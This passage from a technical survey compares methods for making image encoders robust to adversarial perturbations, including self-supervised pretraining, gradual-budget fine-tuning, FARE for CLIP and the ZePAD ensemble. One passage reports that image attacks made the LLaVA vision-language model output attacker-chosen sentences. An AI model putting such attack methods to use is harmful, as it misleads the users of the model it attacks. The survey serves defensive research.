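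One reason to be sceptical is that the paper doesn't give the perturbation budget, although the RobustBench figure it cites is for 8/255. If the tests used a smaller budget, high clean and robust accuracy together would be much less surprising. The paper also gives few details of the adversarial fine-tuning, which raises robust accuracy 12 points above that of the best linear probe. Earlier methods in the paper's comparison gain about 5 to 19 points from this step, so the gain isn't unusual, but none of them reaches 83% clean accuracy.

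The comparison table also contains at least one mistake. It lists RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained probe, as 8.72%, the figure another table gives for CIFAR-100. For AdvCL with a clean-image probe, it lists 73.2% clean and 37.5% robust accuracy, while Fan and colleagues reported 80.9% and 42.6%.

3SAT also pretrains with five-step PGD, the setting that left BYORL with 1.1% robust accuracy. The two methods attack different images, so 3SAT may avoid that failure. If its encoder did mask gradients, AutoAttack should usually have exposed the masking. But Fang and colleagues don't explain why such a weak training attack works so well for 3SAT.

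Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction. The paper links to a code repository, so a test could take fairly little work. A researcher could run AutoAttack at 8/255 on the fine-tuned network, then repeat the fine-tuning from scratch and try an attack designed for this method. Until someone does this, the claim for 3SAT is promising but doesn't count as a counterexample to the trade-off.

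### Clean accuracy against a matched baseline

Fan and colleagues provide the best basis for a comparison, because they tested several methods on the same architecture with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table below gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, except for the two normal baselines, which come from Kim and colleagues, who used PGD, and the figures for DynACL and 3SAT, which come from Fang and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

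| Pretraining | No fine-tuning of the encoder | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with labels | 92.8% / 0.0% | – |
| Normal SimCLR | 91.3% / 0.6% | – |
| Adversarial, with labels | 79.8% / 42.2% | 79.9% / 46.2% |
| Adversarial pretext tasks | 78.3% / 16.1% | 81.2% / 48.1% |
| RoCL | 79.9% / 28.4% | 81.0% / 47.9% |
| ACL | 77.9% / 39.1% | 82.2% / 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 80.9% / 42.6% | 83.6% / 49.8% |
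| DynACL | 77.4% / 45.0% | 81.8% / 50.5% |
| 3SAT (unreproduced) | 89.1% / 49.7% | 93.6% / 66.8% |

After adversarial fine-tuning, every network pretrained without labels has higher clean and robust accuracy than the one pretrained adversarially with labels. Excluding 3SAT, AdvCL has the largest gain in clean accuracy. It closes 3.8 points of the 13-point gap between the supervised robust network and the normal one, and its robust accuracy is 3.6 points higher than the supervised robust network's. Self-supervised pretraining therefore improves the trade-off, but AdvCL is still 9 points less accurate on clean images than the normal network.

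The pretraining methods also differ much more in robust accuracy when the encoder is frozen than after adversarial fine-tuning. Again excluding 3SAT, the range is 16% to 45% with a frozen encoder and 48% to 51% after fine-tuning. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that most of the robustness comes from fine-tuning.

Supervised training with extra images has done better than these methods. The baseline PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench, trained with labels and a million generated images, is about the same size as AdvCL's network and has the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is about 7 points higher. This suggests that the largest gains haven't come from training without labels, though pretraining may still be useful because it could be combined with generated images.

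Besides 3SAT, one variant of RoCL comes close to keeping normal clean accuracy at 8/255. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a RoCL encoder adversarially while keeping the self-supervised loss. With a ResNet-18, they report 49.7% robust accuracy and 91.3% clean accuracy, which is 1.5 points below normal training. But the same procedure gave 84.7% clean accuracy with the larger ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 result seems more likely to reflect an unusually good run or an error than a method that works only on the smaller network. Its robust accuracy may also be too high, because it was measured with PGD, which overestimated the robustness of RoCL's linear probe by 11 points.

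Claims of robustness without a loss of accuracy also depend on which attacks the tests include. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) evaluates its defence with five attacks, at least two of which add the same pattern to every image. The five don't include AutoAttack, so the paper's results can't be compared with those in the table.

BYORL has the smallest well-tested loss in clean accuracy, 1.6 points relative to normal BYOL at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5. But Raghunathan and colleagues got 96.4% clean accuracy, about 3 points more than BYORL, from normal self-training with the same 500,000 extra images and a different architecture. At a budget of 8/255, no independently confirmed result matches the clean accuracy of a normally trained network.

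## Fine-tuning pretrained models to be robust

Adversarial pretraining takes a lot of compute, and few of the encoders people download were pretrained this way. Most users start from an encoder trained on ordinary images and try to make it robust while adapting it to their own task. Researchers call this robust fine-tuning.

Earlier studies found that pretraining can help or hurt. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported that adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy when it starts from a pretrained network. *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (2023) found that networks can inherit brittleness from a normally pretrained encoder. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarially trained ImageNet models are less accurate than normal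 ones on ImageNet, but often more accurate after fine-tuning on another dataset.

### Forty starting points

The broadest comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, by researchers at Université Laval, the Mila institute and the company Thales. They fine-tuned each of 40 pretrained networks, or backbones, with both adversarial training and TRADES, in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and a linear probe for 50 epochs. The six datasets had only 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. Training always used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. They tested the networks on clean images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes).

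The best result came from ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, after pretraining with labels on the larger version of ImageNet and 50 epochs of TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five kinds of test images. Convolutional networks also came first on each dataset separately. Averaging the published scores by type of pretraining gives these accuracies:

| Pretraining | Backbones | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Linear probe |
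|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one dataset | 20 | 35% | 8% | 10% |
| Labels, two datasets in turn | 6 | 43% | 9% | 16% |
| Labels and adversarial examples | 5 | 40% | 13% | 17% |
| Images only | 4 | 33% | 6% | 9% |
| Images and captions | 3 | 49% | 10% | 18% |
| Captions, then labels | 2 | 38% | 7% | 21% |

Adversarial pretraining helped most when compute was limited. The main ranking in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is based on how many other backbones each one beats on each dataset and kind of image. Adversarially pretrained backbones took the top four places after 5 epochs of fine-tuning and the top eight with linear probes, but none ranked above ninth after 50 epochs. Their lead with linear probes disappears in the table's averages, probably because a frozen encoder that fails under attack can still do well on clean and corrupted images.

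The low average for image-only pretraining is weak evidence against self-supervision. All four backbones in this group are transformers, while two of the three caption-trained backbones are ConvNeXts. Captions also indirectly influenced two of the four, the EVA-02 networks, because these learn to predict a caption-trained encoder's features for hidden parts of an image. The other two, a masked autoencoder and DINO, average 28% after 50 epochs.

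It is fairer to compare backbones with the same architecture. These are the results for ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, after 50 epochs:

| Pretraining of ViT-Base | Images | TRADES | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Labels and adversarial examples | ImageNet | 30.9% | 25.8% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 17.8% | 22.1% |
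| CLIP | 2 billion captioned images | 42.8% | 28.5% |

On the same pretraining images, the masked autoencoder came within about 5 points of supervised pretraining, while DINO scored far lower. So the choice of self-supervised method mattered more than whether pretraining used labels. The scores don't show how much clean accuracy each backbone lost, because clean images make up only a fifth of the average.

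*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that image-only backbones gain the most from size, improving by 80% from medium to large networks, compared with 43% for supervised ones. But its ranking counts the DINO network as medium, although it is a ViT-Base and the paper lists it elsewhere as large. Moving it to the large group lowers the 80% to about 43%, roughly the same as for supervised backbones.

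### Raising the perturbation budget gradually

The rankings also depend on how well each backbone works with the fine-tuning method. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial training can sharply reduce a good pretrained network's clean accuracy. In their first experiment, a transformer and a Swin network lost up to 14% of clean accuracy compared with normal fine-tuning, at a budget of only 1/255. At 4/255 the loss was at least 10%, and in the worst cases clean accuracy fell below 5%.

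The networks seemed to start learning the new task too late. In normal fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on everyday objects, epoch 25 on car models, and past epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were correlated with lower final accuracy (above 0.9 in absolute value). Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that strong attacks distort the useful pretrained features before the network has adapted to the task.

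Their remedy is to start with normal fine-tuning and then raise the budget gradually. If ε is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon & t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

With 50 epochs in total, they set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. The table shows their results for ConvNeXt-Base at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under a ten-step attack.

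| Pretraining | Budget during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Everyday objects | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Labels | Gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Captions | Fixed | 3.1% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 42.1% | 2.8% / 1.6% |
| Captions | Gradual | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Labels and adversarial examples | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
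| Labels and adversarial examples | Gradual | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

The first two rows use the same network, training images and number of epochs. On cars, changing only the schedule, from fixed to gradual, raised clean accuracy by 19.3 points and robust accuracy by 14.5, so that much of the loss under the fixed budget was due to the training method. The comparison favours the fixed budget, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate for it and reused those settings for the gradual schedule. Robust accuracy was only about a point lower under AutoAttack in the cases they checked.

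Across six normally pretrained backbones and five datasets, the gradual schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 cases at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but lowered robust accuracy in nine. For a ViT-Base on dog breeds, for example, clean accuracy rose from 56.4% to 70.7% while robust accuracy fell from 20.0% to 15.7%. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a measure that averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to ε, and the gradual schedule scored higher on it in every case. But this average includes clean accuracy, so a higher score doesn't mean a network is more robust at the full budget.

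The choice between gradual schedules also involves a trade-off. With a Swin network on cars, ramping up the budget between epochs 5 and 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy, while ramping it up between epochs 12 and 37 gave 84.7% and 43.2%. Starting at epoch 25 and reaching the full budget only at the end cut robust accuracy to 24.8% without improving clean accuracy further. Jumping from zero to the full budget at epoch 12 left the network with 1.9% clean accuracy.

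The table only partly supports the claim by some earlier researchers that robust fine-tuning needs an adversarially pretrained backbone. On aircraft, adversarial pretraining with a fixed budget gave 24 points more robust accuracy than normal supervised pretraining with a gradual budget, at almost the same clean accuracy. But on cars, the caption-trained network with a gradual budget beat both adversarially pretrained results on clean and robust accuracy.

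The schedule can also change which kind of pretraining looks best. With a fixed budget on cars, a CLIP ViT-Base reached 4.9% clean accuracy and one pretrained with labels reached 12.7%. With a gradually increasing budget, CLIP was ahead by 86.7% to 73.4%, and its robust accuracy was three times as high. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* kept the budget fixed, so its rankings may partly reflect how well each backbone trains when the full budget applies from the start. DINO's low score could have the same cause, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test any image-only self-supervised backbones.

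### Making CLIP robust without labels

CLIP-type encoders can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The image encoder φ turns an image into a vector, a text encoder ψ does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and the classifier picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Zero-shot classifiers are as brittle as other normal classifiers.

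An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the image encoder adversarially on ImageNet, using the text vectors of the ImageNet classes as targets. This can distort the features of images outside those classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore proposed FARE, which uses the original encoder's output as the target:

$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{orig}(x) \right\|_2^2.$$

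The attacker looks for an altered image z whose features lie far from the original encoder's features for the clean image x. Training then updates the new encoder to bring the two sets of features closer. Since the attacker can also leave x unaltered, a low loss means that clean images keep nearly the same features too. This resembles DeACL, which also trains a robust encoder to match a normal one.

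Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping an image's features close to the original ones also keeps its zero-shot predictions close. If the features move by a distance D, the image's cosine similarity to any phrase changes by at most 2D divided by the length of the original feature vector. With a vector of length 10 and a shift of 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The theorem doesn't establish how close training can bring the features, so that has to be measured in experiments.

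Fine-tuning used ten-step PGD for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. Robust accuracy is measured against the first two AutoAttack attacks at a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
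| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet than the original CLIP encoder, but it was trained on ImageNet labels, so this isn't a counterexample to the trade-off. A fair comparison would be with CLIP after normal fine-tuning on the same labels.

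On the other datasets, FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at the same training budget. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was also slightly higher, but only because of a two-class medical dataset on which FARE scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. Without that dataset, both methods average about 31% robust accuracy. So at equal robustness, training without labels preserved more of CLIP's accuracy on new tasks. Labels did help on ImageNet, where TeCoA's robust accuracy was 11 points higher.

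FARE still lowered clean accuracy. Training at 4/255 reduced it by 4.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 12 points on other datasets. Accuracy on everyday objects rose from 83.3% to 84.7%, while accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Training at 2/255 instead reduced the average loss to 6 points but lowered robust accuracy from 32.4% to 20.5%. The method is also only partly unsupervised, since its targets come from an encoder that learned from 400 million captions.

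Because FARE roughly preserves the original features, its encoder can replace CLIP's in other systems without any need to retrain them. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Attacks at 4/255 made LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, and in none with the encoder FARE trained at 4/255.

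*Double Visual Defense* (2025) goes further by using adversarial examples during CLIP pretraining itself. It trains on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion captioned images, using equal shares of original and synthetic captions. The text encoder trains on clean data first, then stays frozen while the image encoder trains on adversarial images. To save compute, training starts with small images and two-step PGD, moves to medium-sized images and three steps, and ends with large images and four steps.

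This approach avoids training a robust encoder to match a brittle one. But the captions, the extra images and the adversarial examples could each improve the result, so measuring how much accuracy is lost by making the encoder robust would require a comparison with a normally trained encoder that used the same data. Using such short attacks in training also risks the gradient masking seen in BYORL.

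### A "zero-sacrifice" defence

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes ZePAD, which is meant to make self-supervised encoders robust without any loss of clean accuracy. ZePAD combines three encoders. Two are public self-supervised encoders that the defender fine-tunes on adversarial examples with labels. The defender trains the third on clean local images with SimCLR. Each encoder has its own small classifier, and the system averages the three predictions with weights proportional to

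$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)},$$

where m is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. A classifier that is 95% sure therefore gets about 4.5 times the weight of one that is 60% sure. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

The reported gains in clean accuracy depend on an unusual baseline, the undefended public encoder with its weights frozen. On SVHN, ZePAD raised the average clean accuracy of encoders pretrained on ImageNet from 65.2% to 94.4%. But all three of ZePAD's encoders, unlike the frozen baseline, had trained on SVHN images. Yang and colleagues' normal SVHN network, which had 96.7% clean accuracy, is a better baseline for judging how much clean accuracy ZePAD loses.

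The advantage nearly disappears when the baseline encoders have already been trained on the target dataset. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 93.3% without the defence and 93.6% with it, and individual results ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.3. In the paper's "white-box" tests on CIFAR-10, the defence lowered average clean accuracy from 94.8% to 92.9%.

ZePAD is designed to resist attacks that someone builds from a public encoder without knowing what the final classifier will do. Under such an attack, with a perturbation size of 10/255, it kept about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 14% for the undefended encoders. Standard tests such as AutoAttack are more demanding because they give the attacker the whole classifier. Even ZePAD's "white-box" attacker sees only the two public encoders, not the one that the defender trained locally.

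An ablation test suggests that much of the protection comes from hiding part of the system from the attacker. On a dataset of animal photographs, combining three encoders raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4% without adversarial fine-tuning, and to 74.7% with it. None of the encoders in the first combination had trained on adversarial examples, so that gain probably arose because the attack works poorly against encoders it wasn't built for.

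An attacker with full access could target the clean encoder, which has no adversarial training. Suppose a perturbation makes this encoder assign almost 100% confidence to a wrong class, while the other two remain correct with 60% confidence. ZePAD's weighting rule, which favors more confident encoders, would then give the clean encoder 73% of the vote, and the whole system would be wrong. MixedNUTS limits this problem by fixing the non-robust network's share in advance.

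The rival methods in the paper were also weak. On STL-10, adversarial fine-tuning left a SimCLR encoder with 22.2% clean accuracy and a MoCo encoder with 13.7%, on a task where guessing gives 10%. These results look like the failure that Ngnawé and colleagues found with fixed budgets, so a gradual schedule might have made the comparison much closer. ZePAD may still be useful against attackers who know only the public encoders.
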